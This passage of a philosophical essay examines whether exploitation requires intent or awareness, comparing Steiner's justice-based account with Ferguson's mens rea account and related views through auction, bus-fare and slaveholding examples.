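# Exploitation without intent, and structural accounts of exploitation

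## What exploitation means, and where intent and structure enter

In moral and political philosophy, exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weakness or need for one's own benefit. People bring the charge against sweatshops, lenders to the poor, employers of migrant workers and sellers who raise their prices after a natural disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether exploiters must intend what they do, or at least know that they are doing it. They also disagree about whether exploitation occurs only in what one person does to another, or also in a market or a set of laws that nobody designed to hurt anyone.

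The definition just given opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, last substantively revised in 2022). Its most important word is "unfair". Nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a gap in his opponent's defence, and a sandwich seller does nothing wrong by profiting from other people's hunger. Most philosophers who write on the subject start from this definition, though some end up revising it. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis (2013) denies that exploitation has to be unfair.

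### A deal that both sides want

Slavery leaves its victims worse off, and we don't need a special theory of exploitation to see what is wrong with it. It is harder to explain what is wrong when both sides gain. Suppose a traveller with water to spare meets a hiker lost in the desert and asks $1,000 for one bottle. She pays. The traveller gets $1,000 for water he would hardly have missed, and the hiker survives. This is still a standard example of exploitation. Malmqvist and Szigeti describe a more ordinary case, in which a woman has left a poor country, has few job options in the new one and needs money for food and rent. An elderly man offers to pay her to do his housework. Their point is that exploitation can occur even when everyone consents and benefits.

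The usual explanation of how a deal can wrong someone it benefits is that whether it benefits her depends on what one compares it with. Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, a survey of the theories, gives an example. Two people live off common land and earn 5 units of goods each. One of them fences the land and hires the other, who works all day and produces a surplus of 96 units. The owner does no work and keeps 95 of the 96, so he ends with 100 units and the worker with 6. Had they split the surplus equally, each would have had 53. The worker is 1 unit better off than before the land was fenced and 47 worse off than under the equal split, so she has a complaint only if 53, rather than 5, is the right point of comparison. Vrousalis observes that this choice needs support from some further principle, such as fairness, rights or freedom from domination, and not just arithmetic.

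Economists call the gain that a deal creates the social surplus. It is the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Suppose I would sell my old television for as little as $50 and you would pay up to $100 for it. The surplus is $50. At a price of $75, we each gain $25. At $95, I gain $45 and you gain $5. Any price between $50 and $100 leaves us both better off than no sale, and the price determines only how we divide the surplus.

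Exploitation can't be defined simply as taking too large a share of the surplus, although that definition fits some cases well. If a worker adds $10 an hour to her employer's revenue, could subsist on $2 and gets $3 because she has nowhere else to go, the surplus is $8, of which the employer keeps $7. But in the hiker's case, the definition implies that the dying hiker exploits the traveller who sells her water. Suppose she values her life at $1 million. She pays $1,000 for the water, which is worth almost nothing to him, so the surplus is about $1 million, and she gets 99.9% of it.

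For this reason few theorists now define a fair deal as an equal split. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book *Exploitation* shaped much of the later debate, took the fair price to be the one that an informed buyer and seller, neither under pressure, would reach in a competitive market. Hillel Steiner compares the deal with the one the same people would have made had there been no earlier injustice, and John Roemer makes a similar comparison for whole economies. Others ask whether the weaker party gets enough to meet her basic needs. Each test has well-known counterexamples, but most of the dispute over intent does not depend on which test is right.

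### The exploiter has to gain

Nearly all accounts also require that the exploiter benefit, which separates exploitation from other ways of treating people badly. An employer who turns an applicant away solely because of her race wrongs her, but he gains nothing from it, so it would be odd to say that he exploits her. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two hospital examples. Senior staff who insult medical students abuse them, but nobody gains. Interns who work long hours for low pay are a better candidate for exploitation, because the hospital or its patients plausibly benefit.

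Vrousalis adds that without the condition we could not distinguish exploitation from an attempt at it. A man who offers to save a drowning child for a million dollars but immediately withdraws the offer has behaved exploitatively without exploiting anyone.

It is less clear what counts as a gain. Vrousalis (2013) requires a net benefit, meaning that the exploiter's overall well-being goes up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this requirement is too strong, because someone who takes an unfair profit and then runs into unforeseen costs has still exploited his victim. The entry leaves open the harder case of a sweatshop owner who drives his workers to exhaustion for gain but gains nothing because the product has no market value. Most recently, Ehring (2025), in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, distinguishes getting what one currently wants from having one's real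 interests served, and denies that an exploiter must benefit in the second sense.

The distinction matters when the supposed exploiter is a market or a legal code, which has neither wants nor interests, though it may seem minor when the exploiter is a person, who has both.

### Dealings and structures

The traveller and the hiker are an example of transactional exploitation, which occurs in a particular dealing between identifiable parties. Structural exploitation is part of social rules, markets or property relations, or is produced by them. Some feminists, for instance, describe traditional marriage as exploitative because it takes advantage of inequality between men and women and deepens it. They are criticising the institution as well as the husbands who behave badly.

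The word "structural" covers several ideas. Matt Zwolinski uses it for exploitation that results from unjust background conditions. Maeve McKeown uses it for cases where social systems narrow the options of disadvantaged groups to the advantage of more powerful ones. Gabriel Wollner uses it for cases where a person's place in the structure means she cannot maximise her revenue without taking unfair advantage of others. All three uses allow for an ordinary exploiter, who gains from another person in a dealing between them.

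Roemer's early work, and the work of later economists who built on it, does not need one. On this approach, a person is exploited, roughly, if she puts more labour into the economy than it took to make the goods she consumes. Someone who works 50 hours a week and lives on goods that took 30 hours of labour to make is exploited. An exploiter is someone who consumes goods that took more labour to make than she contributes. The theory sorts people into exploited and exploiters without pairing them up, so there may be no more specific answer to "exploited by whom?" than "the exploiters".

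A structure can be the source of a person's vulnerability without gaining from it. Where marriage law leaves wives dependent on their husbands, the husbands profit from the dependence and the law does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry therefore warns against moving from the claim that rules make exploitation possible to the claim that the rules themselves exploit. It treats the second claim as less plausible because it conflicts with the benefit condition.

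### How much the exploiter has to have in mind

We can rank the states of mind in which one person might gain unfairly from another, from the most deliberate to none at all, and ask how far down the ranking a case can fall and still count as exploitation.

Intent is at the top. It means aiming at something either for its own sake or as a means to something else. In Vrousalis's example, a man finds someone in a pit and could easily get him out. He offers to do it for a million euros or, failing that, a signature on a sweatshop contract. He deliberately uses the other man's plight as a means of getting the money.

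Foresight comes below it. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, imagines a businessman who opens a shop in a region because he wants a presence there. He foresees that local conditions will let him pay his few employees an unfairly low wage, but he would have opened the shop without that saving.

Awareness is the belief that one's gain wrongs the other party. Foresight doesn't require it, since an employer may foresee exactly what he will pay and sincerely think it fair. Awareness, in turn, doesn't require knowledge that the gain is wrongful. In Ferguson's example, a seller believes that prices ending in an odd number are unfair on Tuesdays, and on a Tuesday he sells someone an apple for $151. The price is unfair, but not for his reason. His theory is too absurd to give him knowledge of the unfairness, yet he believes he is wronging the buyer and sells the apple anyway.

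A person can also be culpably unaware, meaning they don't believe they are wronging someone but ought to. Some slaveholders may have believed in a natural hierarchy of races and so not thought they were wronging the people they held. They had plenty of evidence to the contrary, so their ignorance was a kind of negligence.

Responsiveness depends on what someone would do, whatever he believes. A landlord who sets rents by feel might quote more to people who have just arrived in the country and have nowhere else to go, and less to people who can walk away, without ever noticing the pattern. If the newcomers had other options, he would quote them less. Strictly speaking, responsiveness is not a step below the others, since the man at the pit is responsive too and would make no offer without the pit. It is listed separately because people like the landlord are responsive without meeting any of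 the other conditions.

At the lowest level, neither side has any reason to think it is wronging the other. Ferguson's example is his own bus ride to work. The return ticket costs, say, $5 every day, but the ride's value to him changes with the weather and with whether he has a class to teach. If a fair price is one that divides the surplus properly, then on most days either he or the bus company gets too much, though nobody can tell which. The fare also does not depend on anyone's weakness.

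*What exploitation is* (Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how people apply the concept. Around 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public read short scenes about people buying and selling mugs and rated each from 0 (not exploitative) to 100. Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. A disrespectful attitude from the exploiter mattered much less, which counts against any theory that makes contempt central to exploitation. We can infer little from this about intent or knowledge, however, since the shopkeeper with his regional branch may be courteous to the people he underpays. The mug scenes are also very different from cases involving deserts or slavery, so the results may not apply to those.

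### What "without intent" can mean

Someone who says that exploitation can happen without intent may be making any of three claims, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

The mildest claim is that the exploiter aims at gain and not at wronging anyone. This must be true of many exploiters. Even the man at the pit may want the money and not care whether he does wrong. Almost every writer in the debate accepts the claim. Ferguson uses the regional shop to defend it, and lists Ruth Sample, Richard Arneson and Steiner among those who think requiring intent is too strong. Steiner's *Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice* (2017) bases the claim on the idea that exploitation is a form of injustice. Vrousalis agrees that exploitation need not be intentional, though he thinks of it as a form of domination.

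Vrousalis also accepts the much stronger claim that a person can exploit someone without knowing that the other person is vulnerable. In his example, a poor man must sell his one valuable possession, an expensive coat, in order to eat. The buyer takes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little, and the poor man accepts because he needs food. According to Vrousalis, the buyer has exploited him, and the buyer's gain is the value of the coat minus what he paid. Vrousalis then changes the case so that the seller accepts because he wrongly believes the buyer is needier. Both men might now reasonably think that the seller is exploiting the buyer, but both would be mistaken.

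Steiner must reach much the same verdict if the seller's poverty comes from an earlier injustice, because he defines exploitation by comparing gains, without reference to beliefs. Ferguson accepts the claim only in part. He holds that the buyer exploits the seller if the buyer should have realised that his gain wronged the seller. If the buyer's mistake was innocent, the sale may still be unfair and wrong the seller, but it is not exploitation.

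The last claim is that exploitation can occur with no identifiable exploiter. Roemer's theory allows this in the sense that nobody need have dealt with the exploited person in a way that looks like exploiting her. The political theorist Iris Marion Young's theory also allows it, since she treats exploitation as a continuing transfer of the fruits of one social group's labour to another. Neither theory denies that some people gain, but neither requires a particular person to have done something to a particular victim. Zwolinski and Wollner do not go this far. In their accounts, people still do the exploiting, though unjust conditions or competitive pressures lie behind it. Ferguson's objection concerns blame. He argues that a group can be blameworthy only if it is a group agent, an organisation whose decisions count as its own and not merely as the sum of its members' decisions. A company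 might meet that test, but property owners in general would not, because they never met or decided anything together.

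## Steiner: exploitation as an injustice that needs no intent

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner gives the most direct argument for exploitation without intent. He argues that violations of people's rights create the conditions in which others can exploit them, and that exploitation is wrong because it is unjust. In his view, an act can be unjust whatever the person doing it intends. He also holds that unfairness and injustice are the same thing, so exploitation can't be unfair without being unjust. He concludes that people can exploit others unintentionally.

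### A robbery before the auction

Steiner first set out his theory in 1984, in *A liberal theory of exploitation*, and meant it to work even for libertarians. Libertarians think justice depends on who owns what and how they came to own it. They don't believe anyone has a claim to a decent income as such, so they can't call a wage exploitative just because nobody could live on it, but they do object to theft. For Steiner, therefore, the earlier injustice that matters is a violation of somebody's rights. As the Stanford Encyclopedia states his view, one person exploits another when such a violation leaves the first with more from their dealing, and the second with less, than they would otherwise have had.

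Steiner's example is an auction. Red is bidding for an item, and a rival would have bid $100 for it. But a thief has robbed the rival, who can no longer bid, and Red gets the item for $75. The seller receives $25 less than she would have without the theft, and on Steiner's theory, Red has exploited her.

Now suppose the thief robs the seller instead. Before the theft, she would not have sold the item for less than $90. Afterwards, she needs money and would accept $70. Red's $75 is now enough, and he gains $15, the difference between his price and the $90 she would have required without the theft.

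These sums compare the actual price with what it would have been without the theft, so they can differ from Red's gain by his own valuation. If he would have paid at most $80, winning the first auction leaves him only $5 better off than losing it, while the seller still gets $25 less than without the theft.

In both versions Red may know nothing about the robbery. He may never have heard of the rival, and the seller may keep her troubles to herself. He intends to buy cheaply, as everyone at an auction does, but he doesn't intend to wrong anyone, doesn't believe he is doing so and has no reason to suspect it. His conduct doesn't respond to anyone's weakness either, because without the theft he would bid the same $75 and lose. This makes him more innocent than the landlord who quotes higher rents to newcomers without noticing it.

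The thief isn't the exploiter either. He gains from the robbery but not from the sale, and he may not know there was an auction. In the first version, he violates the rival's rights, while the person Red exploits is the seller, who gets the low price.

The loss can then pass on to later sales. Suppose the seller had meant to spend her $100 on a desk at another auction. She now has only $75, and the desk's owner sells it to someone else for $80. By Steiner's definition, the buyer of the desk has exploited its owner, who is $20 worse off because of a robbery that neither of them knows about. The owner then has $20 less to spend, and this can go on until someone absorbs the loss by going without. Meanwhile, when the thief uses the stolen money to bid up a price, the seller is the exploiter, because she gets more than she would have without the robbery and the other bidders may have to pay more.

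What counts as exploitation therefore depends on which rights people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an employer who pays a worker $2 an hour. He exploits her if he can pay so little only because someone has unjustly deprived her of other jobs. He doesn't if the wage is low because her skills aren't worth much to anyone or because many other people are looking for the same work, even if she can't live on it and he could easily pay more. Libertarians disagree about how often low wages result from injustice. Robert Nozick held that natural resources start out without an owner and that people may keep what they take first, as long as this leaves nobody worse off. Steiner thinks that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources, and that people who hold more than their share owe compensation to the rest. On his view, landless workers who never received their share have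 had their rights violated even if nobody ever stole from them, and employers who get their labour cheaply as a result are exploiting them.

Steiner's theory implies that the traveller who charges the hiker in the desert $1,000 for water doesn't exploit her if she got lost through her own poor planning and nobody had wronged her. Matt Zwolinski and others treat cases like this as counterexamples.

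### From justice to intent

Steiner leaves intent out of his account of exploitation because of his view of what justice is for. In *Exploitation takes time* (2010), he imagines that everyone agrees on the best use of his latest pay rise, whether that is giving it to charity, paying it in tax or keeping it. Nobody would then need to ask who had a right to the money. We ask because people have different ideas of a good life and their plans conflict. Justice is the standard that settles who may do or have what. Since it has to work between people who don't share each other's aims, it would be strange if it depended on those aims.

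Steiner turns to Immanuel Kant for a more developed form of the same idea. Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) has two parts. The first, on right, asks whether a person's outward conduct is compatible with everyone else having the same freedom under a common law. The second, on virtue, concerns the ends people adopt and the motives they act from. A debtor who pays on time only because he is afraid of the bailiffs has done everything that right requires, though his motive is not admirable. Someone who takes his neighbour's coat to give it to a beggar has wronged the neighbour, however kind his motive was. Kant also connects right with enforcement. Other people can force me to hand over what I owe, but they can't force me to do it gladly, so they have no right to my good motives.

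If exploitation is a kind of injustice, it is a matter of right. Whether Red was greedy or entirely innocent then matters for judging his character, but not for deciding whether he exploited the seller.

Some ordinary legal cases seem to support this. In many legal systems, someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith has to return it because it still belongs to its original owner, even though nobody accuses the buyer of wrongdoing.

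But Red's case differs from the bicycle case, especially in the first version of the auction. The item he bought did belong to the seller, and she sold it willingly. The rival had no duty to bid, so the seller had no right to his $100, and it isn't obvious which of her rights Red violated by paying $75. To say that the sale was unjust to her, Steiner needs not only Kant's point about motives but also the claim that people are entitled to the terms they would have got without the theft. This is easier to accept in the second version, where the thief wronged the seller herself and Red gained $15 of what she lost. Even then, one might think that her claim is against the thief, not Red.

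### Unfair but not unjust

A critic could accept all this about justice and reply that exploitation is unfair, which is a different fault and may well depend on what people know or intend. In his 1958 article *Justice as Fairness*, John Rawls argued that justice and fairness are different concepts. He associated fairness with people who take part in a common activity and have no authority over one another. In his account, unfair conduct often breaks no rule. The unfair person finds a loophole, for example, or makes use of special circumstances in which the others can't enforce the rules. This sounds much like exploitation, and like something people usually do on purpose.

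Steiner denies that unfairness and injustice are separate. The division between right and virtue makes it hard for him to do otherwise, because it leaves no place for a wrong that one person does to another without violating a right. Suppose someone acts unfairly but violates nobody's rights. The people he treats unfairly then have no claim against him, and nobody could legitimately have stopped him. If there is still something wrong with his conduct, it must be a fault of character, which comes under virtue.

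Rawls's examples suggest that we need such a place. If several friends agree to share the cooking and one keeps finding technically valid excuses, the others will think he has wronged them, not just that he has a bad character. Steiner could answer that they have a right against him, since he agreed to do his part. But then Steiner has to find a right behind every case we would ordinarily call unfair, and his theory has none for the hiker who lost her own way. So a critic who thinks the traveller treats the hiker unfairly will probably reject this step too.

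### Walt's objection

Steven Walt's *Comment on Steiner's liberal theory of exploitation* (1984), published in the same volume of *Ethics* as Steiner's original article, objects that the theory implausibly counts too many exchanges as exploitative: "The presence of exploitation is unquestionable. Its omnipresence is questionable." Walt points out that hardly anything people own has a clean history. If we trace a house back far enough, we will probably find that somebody once took the land by force. If a title that results from a rights violation is invalid, and exploitation involves a rights violation, then most unequal exchanges are exploitative.

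One reply on Steiner's behalf is that an earlier wrong makes a present deal exploitative only if it changed the deal's terms. The robbery matters at the auction because it takes away the rival's $100 bid. But the theft of an orchard in the fourteenth century may have no effect on what its apples cost now.

This helps with isolated wrongs, but much less with large-scale conquest or slavery, which affected who owns land and who has to work for whom, and therefore prices nearly everywhere. Ferguson argues on these grounds that Walt's point also holds for accounts that rest on other theories of justice. If unjust advantages are widespread, most deals are probably unfair to one side or the other, including ordinary ones. We also can't say what today's prices would have been without past injustices of that size, because other people would own other things, and the buyer and the seller might not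 exist. In the auction the comparison is easy because the theft happened just before the sale and we know what the rival would have bid.

Steiner could also accept that exploitation is everywhere. Ferguson considers a parallel with Peter Singer, who argued that rich people do far less for the poor than they should. If Singer is right, this fault is extremely common but still a fault. Ferguson replies that we know who the rich are, whereas in most everyday purchases, as with his bus fare, we don't know whom to blame.

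Another possibility is that exploitation comes in degrees. Steiner's theory yields amounts, so we could ignore small shortfalls and focus on large ones. Ferguson doubts that this would single out the cases people call exploitative. Sweatshop workers earn less than they would under just conditions, but so do people who live by picking through rubbish, who are often poorer. It isn't obvious that the sweatshop workers have the larger shortfall. This is a fair criticism of a theory meant to explain why people call sweatshops exploitative. It is weaker if the aim is to work out who has received less than they were entitled to, since the rubbish-pickers have a claim too, whether or not we call them exploited.

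### Does taking advantage need intent?

Ferguson thinks that theories like Steiner's reduce "taking unfair advantage" to the unfairness and leave out almost all of the taking advantage. This matters because the argument about intent has a gap between its third step and its conclusion. Even if exploitation is a form of injustice and injustice doesn't require intent, exploitation might still require it, since a particular kind of injustice can have requirements that injustice in general lacks. For example, if I go home with your umbrella because I think it is mine, I have no right to it and must return it, but I haven't stolen it, because theft requires that I meant to take what wasn't mine.

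Kant's division doesn't close the gap, because it sets aside motives, which are different from intentions. If I leave my coat at your house by accident, I haven't given it to you. I have to intend the gift, but it doesn't matter whether my motive is kindness or a wish to impress my friends. Gifts and contracts belong on the side of right, and both depend partly on what people intend. Taking advantage of someone might also depend partly on intention.

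Steiner has a reasonable answer. Someone who steals an umbrella and someone who picks it up by mistake both owe it to its owner. Intent affects whether we should punish or blame them, but not who should have the umbrella. If exploitation is wrong because it is unjust, and the injustice consists in one person having what another should have had, then intent is irrelevant to what makes it wrong. This answer depends on the claim that nothing else about exploitation is wrong, which Steiner's opponents deny. The handbook chapter *Exploitation* (Ferguson and Steiner 2018) leaves open what makes an exploitative deal wrong. The wrong might lie in adding to an earlier distributive injustice, in which case intent is irrelevant, or in deliberately profiting from someone's vulnerability, in which case intent is part of the wrong.

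We can test the two answers by changing only what Red knows. Suppose that in the second auction he has heard about the robbery, realises the seller is desperate and bids $75 for that reason. She still gets $75 and loses $15. According to Steiner, her complaint is the same as it would be against an innocent Red, and the only difference is that this Red is a worse person. Many people will feel that he has also done something to her that the innocent Red did not, because he has used her trouble to get a bargain. If they are right, she has a complaint beyond the lost $15.

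## Ferguson: exploiters must know they wrong someone, or be at fault for not knowing

Ferguson can explain why the Red who knows about the robbery seems to do the seller a second wrong. In *Are we all exploiters?*, he argues that an exploiter does two things wrong. He gains unfairly, and he does so although he realises, or ought to realise, that his gain wrongs the other person. The innocent Red does only the first, so on this view he isn't an exploiter. Ferguson defends including this mental condition in the definition of exploitation by first raising two difficulties with leaving it out.

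### When nearly every deal is unfair

Ferguson mainly argues against purely distributive accounts, on which a wrongfully exploitative deal is simply an unfair one. He thinks most deals are at least slightly unfair, whichever test of fairness we use. If a fair price divides the gains equally, the price of your last sandwich would be fair only by coincidence. If a fair price is the one people would pay in a just world, past injustices make most actual prices unfair, as Walt argued against Steiner.

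Ferguson gives the example of a bus ride with a $5 return ticket. The other numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the ride costs the company $3 and a fair fare splits the gains equally. On a rainy day when he has to teach, he would pay up to $15, so the fair fare is $9 and he pays $4 too little. On a sunny day with no class, he would pay only $6, so the fair fare is $4.50 and he pays 50 cents too much. If unfair deals are exploitative, he exploits the bus company on the rainy day and the company exploits him on the sunny day.

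Ferguson calls the first difficulty the scope problem. People who condemn sweatshops or price gouging as exploitative mean to single them out, and they can't do this if the word also applies to bus tickets. The blame problem is that we normally blame exploiters, and here we don't know whom to blame. The company doesn't know what the ride is worth to the passenger, and the passenger doesn't know what it costs the company, so we have no reason to blame one rather than the other.

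Ferguson thinks sweatshops must differ from bus rides in kind, not just in degree, because the rubbish-pickers are often worse off than the sweatshop workers and yet their case seems different. He rejects Vrousalis's argument that exploitation can be fair, so he keeps unfairness as a requirement and asks what else exploitation requires.

### What the exploiter has to believe

Ferguson rejects the idea that exploiters must intend to gain unfairly. The businessman with the regional shop is a counterexample, because we blame him for the low wages even though they are only a side effect of his plan.

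A defender of the intent condition could reply that opening the shop and setting the wages are separate decisions. The businessman didn't open the shop to save on wages, but he presumably underpays the staff to save money. We can repair the example by supposing that his company routinely pays the going local rate everywhere, and that he approves the wage because he wants the shop open by June. He then foresees the unfair wage without aiming at it, and it still seems right to blame him.

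The businessman knows that he is underpaying people, but exploitation doesn't require such knowledge. For example, a man sells an apple for $151 while believing that odd-numbered prices are unfair on Tuesdays. He can't know from this theory that the price is unfair, but Ferguson holds that he is still to blame.

One possible requirement is just that an exploiter believe the deal is unfair. Ferguson imagines a man who doesn't meet it because he thinks exploitation is entirely a matter of domination and has nothing to do with fairness. He believes that he dominates a woman and that doing business with her will exploit her, and he goes ahead anyway. He also believes, wrongly, that the terms are fair. It would be strange to let him off because he has a mistaken theory of what makes his conduct exploitative.

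Ferguson answers the objections to requiring a mental state by changing what the exploiter must believe. The exploiter needn't think that his gains are unfair, only that they wrong the other person. The believer in domination and the Tuesday seller both think this. Their belief gives them a reason to take less, and because the terms really are unfair, they should take less. According to Ferguson, ignoring that reason disrespects the other person, which is a wrong in addition to the unfair terms.

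This doesn't fit the examples perfectly. The believer in domination has to think that his profit, and not only his power over the woman, is part of what wrongs her. If the Tuesday seller charged $152, he would sincerely believe that he was doing nothing wrong, while overcharging the customer by a dollar more than before.

Ferguson can answer the case of the $152 apple because he adds a second way to meet the mental condition. He introduces it to cover slaveholders who believed in a natural hierarchy of races. On his full definition, one person exploits another if and only if he gains unfairly from her and either believes that his gains from the transaction wrong her or is culpably unaware that they do. Anyone who charges $152 for an apple should realise that he is wronging the customer.

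Ferguson borrows two terms from criminal law. The unfair gain is the *actus reus*, the wrongful act, and the awareness or negligence is the *mens rea*, the guilty mind. He thinks negligence is probably less bad than awareness, though either is enough for exploitation. A guilty mind alone isn't enough. If the Tuesday seller believes he is wronging the customer but charges a fair $1 for his apple, he hasn't exploited anyone.

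Ferguson's account probably has to rely on the negligence clause in most real cases. Few factory owners think they are wronging their workers, and many say they offer the best job in town. Whether they exploit anyone then depends on whether they ought to know better, and Ferguson gives no test for that. Suppose an owner has read Wertheimer, believes that the competitive market wage is fair, and pays it. If Wertheimer is wrong about fairness, the owner may be underpaying his workers, but it seems harsh to call him negligent for agreeing with a leading authority. So he may not be an exploiter, while a less thoughtful competitor who pays the same wages is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, which Ferguson co-wrote, at first counts people as exploiters if they ought to have believed that their gains wrong the other party, but its closing formula leaves them out. Under that formula, even the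 less thoughtful competitor would not be an exploiter.

### The innocent slaveholder

An anonymous referee gave Ferguson a harder case. A slave owner begins to doubt that slavery is right and looks into the question. Everything he reads defends slavery, and he ends up more convinced than before that it is right. He doesn't believe he wrongs the people he enslaves, and we are to suppose he isn't at fault for that. By Ferguson's definition, he doesn't exploit them.

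Ferguson mostly accepts this. If the man really is blameless, his slaveholding is unfair but not exploitative. Ferguson adds that such owners must have been extremely rare and that exploitation was only one of slavery's wrongs. An owner also could not have escaped the charge of exploitation by refusing to read abolitionists, since people who keep themselves ignorant are usually at fault for their ignorance.

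These replies partly answer the objection, but Ferguson's definition still has an odd result. Suppose enslaved people on two neighbouring plantations do the same work in the same conditions, and the owners make the same profit. One owner knows that slavery is wrong, and the other is the sincere reader. By Ferguson's definition, only the first exploits anyone. The people on the second plantation would have to find out what their owner had read before they could say whether he was exploiting them, though it is more natural to think they could tell from what he took from them.

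Ferguson could say that "exploits" describes what the owner does as well as what happens to the people he enslaves, and that what someone does often depends on what he has in mind. For example, nobody can lie by accident. But an employer can underpay his staff by accident, if his accountant makes an honest mistake. So we need to know whether exploiting is more like lying or more like underpaying.

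### Exploiting someone and being to blame for it

The blame problem is meant to show that exploitation is like lying. We blame exploiters, and we can't fairly blame someone who had no way of knowing he was doing wrong, so exploitation must include some awareness or negligence. But perhaps these are conditions only for blame. Someone could then exploit another person without being to blame, just as the employer with the careless accountant is not to blame for underpaying people.

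Ferguson's *The Paradox of Exploitation* (2013) had worked out a version of this alternative seven years earlier. It discusses a car auction much like Steiner's, in which a pickpocket robs one of the bidders and an innocent buyer gets the car cheaply. On Steiner's theory, the buyer exploits the seller. But exploitation is supposed to be wrong, someone must be responsible for a wrong action, and it is hard to see who that could be here.

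The pickpocket is the obvious person to hold responsible. He didn't foresee the cheap car, but a drunk driver doesn't foresee which pedestrian he will hit, and we hold the driver responsible because he was negligent. To show that we can't always appeal to negligence, Ferguson describes two men stranded on a desert island. One is dying, and the other steals his wallet, expecting to inherit everything soon anyway. A passing ship unexpectedly rescues them, the victim recovers, and months later he has to drop out of an auction because he has no wallet. The thief had good reason to think the theft would have no effects beyond the island, so he wasn't negligent about the auction.

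Ferguson responds by distinguishing what is bad from what is wrong. A house burning down is bad whether lightning or an arsonist caused it, but only the arsonist acts wrongly. Similarly, when an innocent buyer exploits a seller, something bad has happened to her and there is a reason to put it right, but the buyer hasn't acted wrongly. Like someone who buys stolen goods in good faith, he acquires a duty to help correct the injustice once he finds out, and he is to blame if he ignores that duty.

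So the thesis solves the blame problem while still counting the innocent buyer as an exploiter. Although the blame problem didn't require it, Ferguson eventually requires the exploiter to have true beliefs about what makes the deal exploitative, partly because exploitation would otherwise be everywhere.

The 2020 paper makes the blame problem look even weaker as an argument about what exploitation is. There Ferguson says that someone who gains unfairly but blamelessly still wrongs the other party. If people can wrong each other without being to blame, it is unclear why they couldn't exploit each other without being to blame, unless the word "exploit" itself implies blame. He thinks it normally does. He was less sure in the thesis, where he compared "he exploited" with "he blinked" and "he rolled out of bed", which describe things people may or may not do on purpose. He decided there that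 "exploited" could be used either way, although it more naturally suggests that someone did something.

The scope problem is a better argument for a further condition, because it doesn't depend on who is to blame. If exploitation is worth singling out, something has to distinguish it from the everyday unfairness of bus fares, but awareness isn't the only candidate. *How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson 2023) describes the mug survey as partly a test of whether philosophers think exploitation needs more than an unfair division of the gains. Ferguson and colleagues conclude that the answers favour theories that combine unfair gains with power, and they report that people judged a sale especially harshly when the seller's power came from an injustice. A seller can have a monopoly and take most of the gains without thinking about fairness. A definition based on gains and power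 would therefore exclude many everyday purchases without referring to anyone's beliefs. Whether it excluded bus fares would depend on whether passengers had another way to get to work.

Awareness still best explains the second complaint the seller seems to have against the informed Red. But someone who thinks both Reds exploit her can accept this and say that the informed one exploits her in a worse way. Ferguson has shown that this complaint is real and separate from the money, but not that exploitation is impossible without it.

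### Less demanding accounts

Other theorists' accounts of exploitation depend less on what the exploiter knows or believes. We can apply Wertheimer's test of the competitive market price without knowing what the actual buyer and seller believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Richard Arneson thinks that profiting from someone's weakness is objectionable only if it leads to an unfair division of the gains. On this view, selling a sandwich to a hungry person at a fair price isn't objectionable. Arneson's test doesn't depend on the seller's opinion of the price either.

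Ruth Sample seems closer to Ferguson, because she thinks exploiters fail to respect the value of the people they deal with. They see someone's unmet basic needs as a chance to make money. This sounds like an attitude, but the entry argues that in practice her view comes down to two kinds of conduct: taking advantage of past injustice and neglecting what the other person needs to live decently. An employer can neglect his workers' needs without noticing, so her account probably counts some unaware people as exploiters.

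### When the other party consents

Ferguson has since changed his mind about the role of unfairness. In *Exploitation's grounding problem* (2024), he argues that an unfair deal wrongs nobody if both sides validly consent to it. One of his examples is an academic with a secure job who takes badly paid extra work to support her photography. She understands the terms, she doesn't need the money to live on, and nobody has lied to her or threatened her. She could have done the work for nothing, and nobody would say accepting her gift wronged her. Ferguson thinks it would be odd if she had the power to waive all the pay but not some of it.

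Wrongful exploitation therefore requires something that makes consent invalid, such as fraud, coercion or pressure that stops a person thinking clearly. Ferguson says that earlier accounts, including his own, gave this too little weight. The change also affects the mental condition. Suppose the photographer's employer knows that the pay is unfair and believes that he is wronging her. By the 2020 definition, he is exploiting her and knows that he is wronging her. If the 2024 argument is right, his belief is false and she has no complaint against him.

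The exploiter's state of mind still matters, but now mainly because of how he gets the other person to agree. Frauds and threats are usually deliberate, and pressure often is too. But Ferguson points out that a university might have good financial or legal reasons for demanding a very quick answer to a job offer. If the rush stops the candidate from thinking properly, her consent is invalid, whatever the university's reasons. If the salary is also unfairly low, the university apparently wrongs her without meaning to.

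One of Ferguson's arguments about consent also counts against what he said in 2020. He describes planning to sell his old smartwatch, worth $75, to a neighbour for $20, as a favour. Someone might say that his consent makes the low price acceptable because he wanted to do her a favour, but wouldn't if $20 were simply the most he could get. Ferguson objects that the neighbour may be unable to tell why he accepted $20, so whether she wronged him would be a matter of luck.

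But if that objection is good, it also applies to the claim that someone who gains unfairly wrongs the other party even if he is blameless. The innocent Red has no way of knowing about the robbery, so whether he wrongs the seller is also a matter of luck. Ferguson could avoid this by returning to the view in his thesis that the innocent buyer takes part in something bad but doesn't act wrongly. He would then have to say the same about the sincere slaveholder, which is harder to believe than the claim that the slaveholder wasn't an exploiter.

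## Acting on another person's weakness without noticing it

Steiner counts the Red who has never heard of the robbery as an exploiter, while Ferguson counts only people who know they are wronging someone or ought to know. On a view between these two, a buyer who never thinks about a seller's troubles still takes advantage of her if he bids less than he would if she had none. Taking advantage, on this view, requires only that the other person's weakness helps to explain what he does, not that he intends to exploit it or is aware of it.

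The view's test is whether he would have offered her better terms if she hadn't been weak. A doctor who charges poor patients less also adjusts his terms to their weakness, but he isn't taking advantage of them, because he would charge them more if they were richer.

### Three illustrations

A man offers $8,000 for a used van. He then hears that the seller has to pay her overdue rent by Friday, and he drops his offer to $5,000. He would have stayed at $8,000 if she had not owed rent, so by the test he takes advantage of her. He knows that she is desperate, but he may think he is just haggling and not wronging her.

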